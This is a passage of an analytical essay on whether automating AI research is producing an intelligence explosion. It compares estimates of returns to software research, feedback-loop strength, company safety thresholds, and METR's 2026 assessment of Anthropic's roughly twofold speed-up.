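| None | 100 | 1.00 times | 0.50% |
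| 2 times | 75 | 1.33 times | 0.33% |
| 10 times | 55 | 1.82 times | 0.09% |
| 100 times | 50.5 | 1.98 times | 0.01% |

At first, improvements in the second process greatly increase overall efficiency, perhaps enough to push the loop's strength above 1. But the first process still needs 50 units, so overall efficiency can never quite double. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". It stops unless AI also learns to improve the first process.

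A spurt can also end because the part that AI is improving reaches a natural limit. If the low-level code that runs a model's calculations already achieves half the efficiency that the chip allows, AI can at most double that efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve much more.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to give the biggest boost to work that takes little computing to check, such as reducing the cost of running a finished model or getting better answers from it. They expect a smaller boost to designing new model architectures, because testing one may require training a large model. A record of which algorithms AI has improved, and how close each is to its limit, would therefore help distinguish a spurt from a longer acceleration.

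A spurt can meet the elasticity condition while it lasts. Cunningham and colleagues accept this and write that even a local acceleration "would be notable". Tadepalli's definition excludes a spurt because its growth rate eventually stops rising. Whether a spurt passed the three-years-in-one test would depend on how much progress it produced before it ended. The elasticity condition doesn't determine that amount, because a loop with a strength of 1.1 could deliver a twofold improvement or a millionfold one, depending on when the loop weakens.

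### When AI pays for more chips

All these calculations leave out the economic loop, in which revenue from AI pays for more chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, working paper, April 2026) models this loop together with the technological loops between fields of research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of the loops overcomes diminishing returns.

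Loops that are too weak on their own can produce acceleration together. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.6 per cent and hardware progress by 0.5 per cent, while a 1 per cent improvement in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.6 per cent and software progress by 0.5 per cent. With hardware fixed, the software loop has a strength of 0.6, so progress slows. If both improve together, a 1 per cent gain in each speeds up progress in each by 1.1 per cent, and both accelerate. For less symmetrical cases, the economists put all the elasticities into a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which measures the strength of the whole system. Growth accelerates if the eigenvalue is above 1.

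In one simple simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, gives a still lower threshold for the economy as a whole. Automating 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and automating 8 per cent would double the economy's long-run growth rate. A task in hardware research counts for about ten times as much as a task in final goods production, because returns to research have historically diminished much more slowly in hardware than in other sectors.

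The 13 per cent figure depends on the assumption that the tasks left to people never become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, but that AI could overcome them by taking over new tasks quickly enough. If the feedback loops only just pass the threshold, output may still take many decades to reach the model's singularity.

Neither result is evidence that software alone would be enough. In the six-year simulation, the 5 per cent of automation outside software matters because it helps improve and pay for hardware, which a software-only test holds fixed.

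Whether a company counts as having self-sustaining acceleration could depend on whether the definition allows hardware to grow. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, the software loop has a strength of 0.56, which is 0.44 below the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining acceleration. Their equation with economic loops suggests that if each ECI point raised the company's budget by about 7 per cent, the extra training compute alone would close that gap. The company would then pass with the economic loop included but still fail the software-only test. Nobody has measured how much budgets respond to capabilities. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors fund most of their spending, and investors' expectations may matter more than current sales.

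Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips. The two chip loops are also slower, because they depend on factories and construction, and easier to interrupt. For example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such cancellations could slow a loop that needs new chips, but would not directly affect one that runs on the chips a company already has.

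## Defining it by a measured speed-up inside AI companies

An AI company can check whether its own progress has sped up without knowing r, σ or the strength of a feedback loop. It compares its current pace of improvement with that of an earlier period, then estimates how much of the difference AI caused. Companies treat a positive result as a warning and don't call it an intelligence explosion, but these tests are the closest thing to a direct observation of the speed-up that the other definitions are used to predict.

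### Where the companies set their thresholds

Anthropic sets its threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its safety measures to its models' abilities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause of the change, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

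The second condition concerns only *faster* growth in computing power, so a company can meet it while its stock of chips keeps growing at the usual rate. Every software-only definition, however, holds that stock fixed.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets a higher threshold. Its most serious level requires AI to produce a generational improvement, such as the step from the o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. A superhuman AI research scientist would also meet this threshold, whatever the measured pace. A lower level requires AI to help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant.

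The May 2024 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gave a threefold rise in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of significant acceleration. By September 2025 the framework had dropped the number and referred only to substantial acceleration from historical rates, which leaves more to the company's judgment. A separate level applies if AI can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost.

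OpenAI also tracks its progress by what its systems can do. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it reported that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Neither milestone specifies a rate of progress, so OpenAI could reach both without showing that its models were improving any faster.

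### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough measurement so far comes from METR, an outside evaluator. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. The evaluators did not try out Anthropic's unreleased models themselves.

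Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear criteria for success. They would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 times or 3 times.

Their main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

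That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The range is wide because a capability index has no natural unit. Test results show which models solve which tasks, but an analyst has to decide how much harder one task is than another. If the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty than the analyst assumes, recent models have advanced more than their scores suggest.

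The ratio also depends on which companies are included, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own record is the better guide.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

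AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers told METR of "signs of life" that might soon lead to such contributions. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said the details could help other developers speed up. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which analysts need for the other definitions. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not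 have settled the argument.

Anthropic also withdrew from a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety research. One METR team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. These are reasons for some caution, but METR had an incentive to be polite to the company rather than to find a large acceleration. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

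### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic has moved closer to saying that AI has doubled the pace of its research. Its public risk report in August said that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) noted that the company had also become less confident, because its most concrete tests no longer captured further gains. In the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR used one of the private report's leading indicators to calculate a speed-up of 1.97, which is hard to distinguish from 2.

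METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

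The published figures alone don't settle the matter. The main estimate is 1.9, slightly below 2, and the baseline may be too low. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained earlier rate, whereas METR compared the past year with a 19-month period that included a relatively slow stretch. If the fastest sustained rate was 20 per cent above the average for that period, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

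The figure is lower still if AI has to account for the whole doubling, because only 80 per cent of the increase is attributed to AI. At 1.9 times the old pace, the increase is 0.9, and 80 per cent of that is 0.72. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, the figure that the AI Futures Project used to revise its forecasts. But the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the acceleration, and METR's estimate easily meets that standard. Cotra's reading is reasonable given METR's overall judgment, which also reflects the redacted evidence, though someone who relied only on the benchmark scores could reasonably disagree.

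### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger speed-up of researchers. Growth in training compute also improves capabilities, and that growth has not sped up. To double overall progress, software must therefore improve three times as fast if it and training compute used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if software contributed two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

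Cotra gives labour and experimental compute equal weight as inputs to software research, so the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress 2 to 3 times faster therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months the company needs still more labour to keep up that pace. She estimates that the speed-up would take about 10 times as much labour in October 2026.

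She compares the speed-up to a researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, not to each researcher gaining nine colleagues. Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same effect by hiring, because people would have duplicated each other's work.

The estimate depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If labour's weight were a third instead of a half, which is the share of salaries in an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the same software speed-up would take 8 to 27 times as much labour, even if ideas got no harder to find. If AI also helped researchers learn more from each experiment, they would need less labour. Cotra points out that Anthropic staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times in October, close to her figure. Those reports come from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

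She then says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The arithmetic above explains how large the present speed-up may be, but it doesn't show that the speed-up will compound. The step about easy ideas counts against compounding, since Anthropic needs more and more help from AI just to stay at twice its old pace.

### Code, agents and the work people no longer do

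Companies also publish figures on the research process. These are easier to collect than a rate of progress, but they are less direct evidence of a speed-up.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that the company's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. They call this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures quantity and not quality. Anthropic doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one obvious reason to inflate the number.

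Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated how much more research such a rise implies. Assuming that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, he found that researchers' output more than doubled under every economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

A simple case makes his result easier to understand. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on everything else, and that they now divide their time as well as possible. If AI has sped up only the coding, an eightfold rise in code implies the following:

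| How easily code replaces other work (σ) | Speed-up of coding | Rise in research output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 2.9 times |

The last column hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel out. When code is a poor substitute for other work, extra code adds less to research, but researchers could only have produced so much of it if coding had become much faster. The share of time spent on coding matters more. If researchers spent a fifth of their time on it instead of half, research output at a σ of 1 rises only 1.5 times.

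The strongest objection is that the extra code may have little value. One reader of Kwa's note argued that developers can now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. Another comment addressed the extreme case in which code can't replace any other work. In that case, if half the work is not coding and nobody writes useless code, code output can't double, let alone rise eightfold. So either code has replaced some of the thinking people used to do before writing it, or much of the new code has little value. Kwa's models capture the first possibility, but his assumption about quality excludes the second.

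Tom's Hardware reported two more of Anthropic's figures. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody has audited these results, and Anthropic published them days after filing to go public. Even if they are exact, a 52-fold gain on one repeated exercise may be a poor guide to how much a model could speed up code that specialists have already spent months improving.

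At OpenAI, agents do 3.1 days of work for every day a human researcher works, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. A day of agent work may not be worth a day of human work. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise by less than its measures of activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks. OpenAI's follow-up in November tracks results as well as activity, including the number of experiments and the company's own version of the ECI. The index is more useful than the experiment count for this definition, because a company could run three times as many experiments without learning more.

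The share of Anthropic's research that AI completes with only high-level supervision comes closer to describing who does the work. It rose from 1 to 26 per cent in five months. In Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's automation data and projects that Claude would be leading internal research by mid-2027 and might nearly finish automating it by the end of that year. This extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones. A rising share also doesn't measure how much the work has sped up, because AI could take over a quarter of the tasks and do them no faster than people did.

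### What staff surveys can show

Researchers' estimates of how much AI helps them vary with the survey question. In METR's survey, technical workers estimated that AI made the *value* of their work 1.4 to 2 times as high, but their median estimate for *speed* was 3 times. METR (2026) expected this gap because people can use AI to do many low-value tasks. Respondents thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

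In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, which relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier evidence that people judge these things badly. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

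METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from that model was very low, because of other evidence such as its own tests. A survey too weak to show that AI *can't* automate research is also too weak to show that staff have become 4 or 12 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all its AI if every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. The essay calls this very unlikely for the models of spring 2026. By Cotra's arithmetic, however, a doubling of progress in October would need at least a fourfold gain.

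The best argument for surveys is that controlled experiments have become difficult. METR used to give developers tasks to do with and without AI and compare the times. By February 2026, many more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI (METR, 2026). Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the experiment underestimate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. Repeating the same survey question every few months at least shows whether the speed-up is rising or falling, provided that respondents' optimism stays about the same.

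### Naam's sceptical case

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. By that estimate, its present strength is 0.1 to 0.2 of the self-sustaining level, near the bottom of the range that Cunningham and colleagues' calibration allows.

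Naam also argues that steady progress has required exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to maintain their pace. In September 2026, he saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the data. He expects progress to be very rapid by the standards of almost any other technology, and concedes that forecasters have often underestimated AI.

The best reply uses evidence that was not public when he wrote. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in the trend. By Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line through the company's earlier models, while the later Claude Opus 4.7 scored only about 1 point above it. The unreleased models in METR's assessment don't fit that reading, because they continue along a steeper line. Adding the newest internal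 models raised Anthropic's estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 shortly before.

This answers Naam's claim about the trend but does little to weaken his claim about the loop. He and Cotra agree that ideas are getting harder to find and that AI's help must grow to offset this. They disagree about whether that help will grow fast enough to more than offset it, and a year of faster progress could happen whichever of them is right.

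### Why twice as fast may not be an explosion

Anthropic was adding both chips and staff during METR's assessment. Suppose that larger training runs supplied half of the company's earlier progress and that their contribution has not changed. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, larger training runs account for 0.5 of that 1.9 and software accounts for the other 1.4. If Anthropic stopped increasing its training compute, the pace would drop at once to 1.4 times its old level. It would probably fall further if the company also stopped hiring and buying chips for experiments. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, so the company has had plenty of money to hire staff and buy chips.

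In the same example, software is improving at 2.8 times its earlier pace. Davidson and Houlden's test, three years' progress in one, requires software to improve at about six times its earlier pace with computing power fixed. Anthropic could therefore pass its own test comfortably and still be less than halfway to theirs. The r test concerns returns after full automation, so a speed-up during partial automation is weak evidence about them.

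The larger gap is that a measured speed-up doesn't show what happens next. Suppose a new tool doubles a company's research effort once, and β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 1. With effort otherwise constant and no duplicated work, software improves twice as fast at first, but its growth rate falls back to the old level by the time software has doubled.

METR's analysis bears mainly on whether Anthropic's scores jumped once or began to follow a steeper line. The newer models make the steeper line more likely. An explosion, however, requires the line to keep getting steeper, and a single year is too short to tell. These three histories all produce 1.9 years of progress, at the old pace, in the first 12 months:

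| Pace since October 2025, relative to the old pace | Progress in the first 12 months | Progress in the next 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at 1.9 | 1.9 years | 0.95 years |
| Rises evenly from 1.2 to 2.6 and keeps rising | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Falls evenly from 2.6 to 1.2, then returns to 1 | 1.9 years | 0.5 years |

The competing shapes would look quite different by spring 2027, if the benchmarks were still hard enough to measure the newest models. Epoch AI has already fitted capability data with a straight line, a line with one break, and several curves that keep getting steeper. Anthropic's scores would be evidence of compounding if one of those curves predicted the scores of new models better than a line with a single break in late 2025. A good fit to models already in the data would be much weaker evidence, since a more flexible curve can usually be made to match them.

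The curve could also steepen because the supply of chips is growing faster, so analysts would have to subtract the effect of growth in computing power and staff. A more direct test would give some research teams a company's newest model and others the previous one, with equal staff and computing power. The difference in their results would show how much each new generation adds to research, which could be compared with the 15 per cent per ECI point that the feedback-loop test requires. A gain per point that grew from one generation to the next would be better evidence of compounding than another year of progress at twice the old pace.

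Companies could also publish how fast their algorithms are improving, separately from the effect of larger training runs. METR has seen Anthropic's estimates, but the public has not, so most outside analysts still infer the rate from published models and guess how much research went into them.

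## The first dispute: how fast software has improved and how much research it took

Every estimate of r divides growth in software by growth in research effort, and researchers disagree about both numbers. Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated r for computer chess and several other fields in 2024. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill followed in 2025 with estimates for computer vision and language models. Tadepalli compares these with Forethought's figures and his own:

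| Estimate | Field | Method | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | Gains in playing strength against tests run | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | Efficiency against papers published | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | Efficiency against papers published | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several fields | Efficiency doubling times against growth in inputs | – | 1–4 |
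| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | AI at full automation | A computer-vision estimate, adjusted by judgment | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Mostly language models | Efficiency against staff numbers | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but they aren't independent. Davidson and Houlden started from an earlier Epoch AI figure for computer vision, and Ho and Whitfill then measured the same field again. Only one range, for language models, is entirely above 1. Even the chess figure is well above the 0.25 to 0.32 that Epoch AI reports for the American economy as a whole, so diminishing returns seem to be much milder in software than in research generally.

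### Why researchers turned to chess and image recognition

Few fields of software have good records of both progress and research effort, but chess does because of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program. Whenever its developers adopt a change, they estimate how much it adds to the program's Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength. Erdil and colleagues converted each gain into the increase in computing time that would raise the rating by the same amount. They measured research effort by counting the tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

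For the other fields, they had only an average rate of progress over several years, which they compared with the number of people publishing relevant papers. They began with a wide range of possible values for r and updated it on that single data point. One data point isn't enough to check how well a model fits, so the results depend heavily on the starting assumptions. The central estimates were 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle.

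Epoch AI gave most weight to chess because its data were the best. Forethought gave more weight to computer vision because image-recognition systems are closer to the AI that might automate research. There is a reasonable case for each choice, but the chess estimate is below the threshold and the vision estimate is above it. Neither estimate is precise enough to rule out a value on the other side. The threshold is only a little over one standard error above the chess estimate, and Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for vision, 0.8 to 2.4, includes the threshold.

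The vision estimate also depends on whose measurement of progress the analyst uses. OpenAI found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months from 2012 to 2019, while Epoch AI found that it doubled every nine months from 2012 to 2022. If research effort grew at the same rate in both periods, using OpenAI's figure instead of Epoch AI's would cut an r of 1.4 to about 0.8.

### How fast language models have improved

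Estimates for language models avoid the problem of borrowing from another field, but they disagree about the rate of progress:

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Computing power for pretraining | 2.7 times | 1.8–6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Computing power to run a finished model | 3.2 times | 1.5–6.8 |
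| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | All software improvements | 3.5 times | 2–37 |
| Ho (February 2026) | All software improvements | 10 times | – |

Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. Other researchers round this to a threefold efficiency gain each year. The figure is historical because the data end before developers began training models to reason at length.

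A pretraining estimate leaves out gains from what developers do to a model afterwards, including further training on particular tasks, better prompts and access to tools. Forethought cites an analysis in which single innovations of this kind often improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase would. But each figure applies to a particular kind of task, so multiplying them together wouldn't give a yearly rate for AI as a whole.

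Whitfill and colleagues and Ho (2026) both try to cover all the stages. Their estimates differ by almost a factor of three, although Whitfill and colleagues' range easily includes Ho's figure. If research effort grows 2.3-fold a year, a 3.5-fold yearly gain in software gives an r of about 1.5, and a tenfold gain gives 2.7.

Algorithmic progress is hard to measure partly because nobody observes it directly. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, analysts usually estimate how much of the improvement in AI came from extra training compute and attribute the rest to algorithms, much as economists measure productivity growth. Errors in the compute figures therefore carry over into the algorithmic estimate, and outsiders have had little reliable information about training compute since 2024.

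The leftover also includes better data. Suppose a company pays specialists to write thousands of worked examples, and these improve its next model. The analyst counts the improvement as software progress but probably leaves the specialists' work out of research effort. The estimate of r is then too high. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. If he is right, this error could be serious.

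### What prices show about the cost of running AI

The r test depends on how quickly AI is getting cheaper to run. Hans Gundlach and colleagues inferred this from the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. They tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Hardware improvements gave about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year. After removing that effect, they attributed a 3.2-fold yearly gain to better algorithms.

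Without such corrections, price cuts look much larger. Tadepalli cites falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Some of that comes from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by using more compute to train it, for instance by training a small model for much longer than usual or teaching it to imitate a larger one. By one estimate, a tenfold cut in running costs takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A company with fixed hardware couldn't keep cutting running costs this way.

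OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family nearly matched GPT-5.5's best performance on professional tasks at less than half the estimated cost. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of better algorithms, extra training and pricing changes. But prices do reflect some software gains that pretraining estimates miss. OpenAI says it got more output from the same hardware by reusing stored results and tuning low-level code, and that its own model made several of these improvements autonomously.

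Tadepalli gives the price-based estimate half the weight in his calculation because it measures the right kind of efficiency. But that estimate covers only a small set of open models between April 2024 and November 2025, so he splits the other half equally among three estimates of training efficiency. Two of these are the pretraining and computer-vision figures. The third, which counts only improvements that work equally well in small and large training runs, is 9 per cent a year.

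Dropping that one low figure and splitting its weight between the other two training estimates would raise Tadepalli's r from 1.07 to about 1.24. Using the price-based estimate alone would raise it to 1.36. His baseline is close to 1 partly because he averages measurements of different things. Averaging is a sensible response to poor data, but the result isn't strong evidence that the true value is near the threshold.

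### How much research produced the gains

The simplest measure of research effort is headcount. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, its staff grew about 2.3-fold per year, and estimates for the leading companies as a group are similar. But headcount includes salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. If a company's sales team grows faster than its research team, headcount overstates the growth in research effort and makes r look too low.

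Researchers also need chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the growth rates of staff, experimental compute and inference compute, weighting each by its share of research spending. They assume, as in their spending-based test of the feedback loop, that companies divide their budgets sensibly.

Suppose software efficiency triples every year, which is about 1.6 doublings. OpenAI's staff doubles about 1.2 times a year, and dividing software growth by staff growth gives an r of 1.29, which implies an explosion. But OpenAI's spending on compute has grown 3.7-fold a year, or about 1.9 doublings. Ho and Whitfill give compute two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third, so research effort grows by about 1.7 doublings a year. The same software progress then gives an r of 0.96, which implies a fizzle.

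Whether compute is counted at all affects r more than the exact weight it gets. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute makes up 59 to 75 per cent of research spending, and any value in that range gives an r between 0.93 and 0.99. Correcting for the falling price of computing changes r more than the choice of weight does, because a 3.7-fold rise in spending buys more than a 3.7-fold rise in computing as prices fall. If chips give 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year, r falls to about 0.83.

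A third option is to count researchers across the whole AI sector, since companies also use ideas from outside. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff in the sector grow by only about 23 per cent a year. The choice of measure then changes r by more than a factor of five:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r, using staff across the sector | r, using OpenAI's staff | r, using OpenAI's staff and compute spending |
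|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (pretraining, rounded) | 5.3 | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| 3.2 times (running costs) | 5.6 | 1.38 | 1.02 |
| 3.5 times (all software, Whitfill and colleagues) | 6.1 | 1.47 | 1.09 |
| 10 times (all software, Ho) | 11.1 | 2.71 | 2.00 |

The first column is probably far too high, because a sector-wide count gives a newcomer at a small firm the same weight as a leading researcher. The other two columns show where better data would help most. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, r is well above 1 with either measure, but if it grows about threefold, whether r is above 1 depends on the measure used.

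These figures don't account for the fact that experimental compute would stop growing in a software-only explosion. On Ho and Whitfill's simplest assumptions, that would cut the effective value of r by two-thirds. The second dispute is about whether such a large cut is justified.

### Counting AI as part of the research workforce

Researchers could treat AI's contribution to research as negligible in historical estimates, but not in recent ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that research effort is now growing much faster, which would lower r unless software progress had sped up too.

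But under their own formula, the share alone doesn't support that inference. Suppose that coding agents went from 0.1 to 10 per cent of a fixed stock of research compute, and experiments fell from 99.9 to 90 per cent. The agents' compute would grow 100-fold, while compute for experiments would fall by about a tenth. If an analyst keeps updating the spending weights, the weighted gain and loss cancel exactly.

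The formula assumes that the company was already dividing its chips well, so moving a chip from an experiment to a coding agent gains about as much as it loses. Better agents increase research effort because they do more useful work with each chip and give the company a reason to move chips to them. The formula includes the chips but not the improvement in the work. Moving chips to agents also increases research effort if the company had previously given them too few.

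The 100-fold figure can also make the growth in AI's work look larger than it is. Measured in tokens, OpenAI's internal use of agents grew only about 22-fold in the same six months. The difference might be due to larger models, which need more computing per token, or to slower growth outside the research teams.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday comes closer to measuring research labour, though its effect on r depends on the value of an agent's day. The following calculation assumes that agents had contributed nothing a year earlier, that staff still grew 2.3-fold and that software efficiency still tripled:

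| Value of an agent's workday, relative to a person's | Yearly growth in research labour | Apparent r |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 times | 1.29 |
| 10% | 3.1 times | 0.98 |
| 25% | 4.2 times | 0.77 |
| 100% | 9.6 times | 0.49 |

If an agent's day of work is worth even a tenth of a person's, r falls below 1. These lower values could be misleading, because software progress may have sped up too. Dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research input gives r only if both rates have been steady for some time, and a sudden influx of AI labour breaks that condition. Older data are therefore easier to interpret, though they describe a kind of research that companies are moving away from.

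The cost of this labour is no longer negligible. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. Someone at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

### Why more history may not settle the matter

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data. Their own work shows why, since the estimate of r depends on how research input is measured. They got an r of 1.89 for language models by counting papers, whereas OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on compute imply about 0.96.

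Both methods miss research from outside the field or company they count. A count of papers about language leaves out work on computer vision, even though language models commonly use "residual connections", which carry information past some of a network's layers and owe much to that work. A count based on one company leaves out academic research. Ho and Whitfill suspect that staff and computing power have grown more slowly in academia than at companies, so including academic research would raise r. But outside ideas may matter less if few of them work at the scale of the largest models.

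The data on software progress are also limited to an average growth rate over several years. Analysts have to assume that progress was steady, although reasoning models may have sped it up. They can't tell from a single average whether progress changed when research effort rose or fell, which is the relationship that r describes.

Even perfect data might not be enough, because the growth equation comes from the study of whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. An intelligence explosion would increase research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so with enough of them it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes. The economist Philip Trammell has suggested a version in which the current level of software limits how much extra effort can achieve.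 This version is more realistic but harder to estimate.

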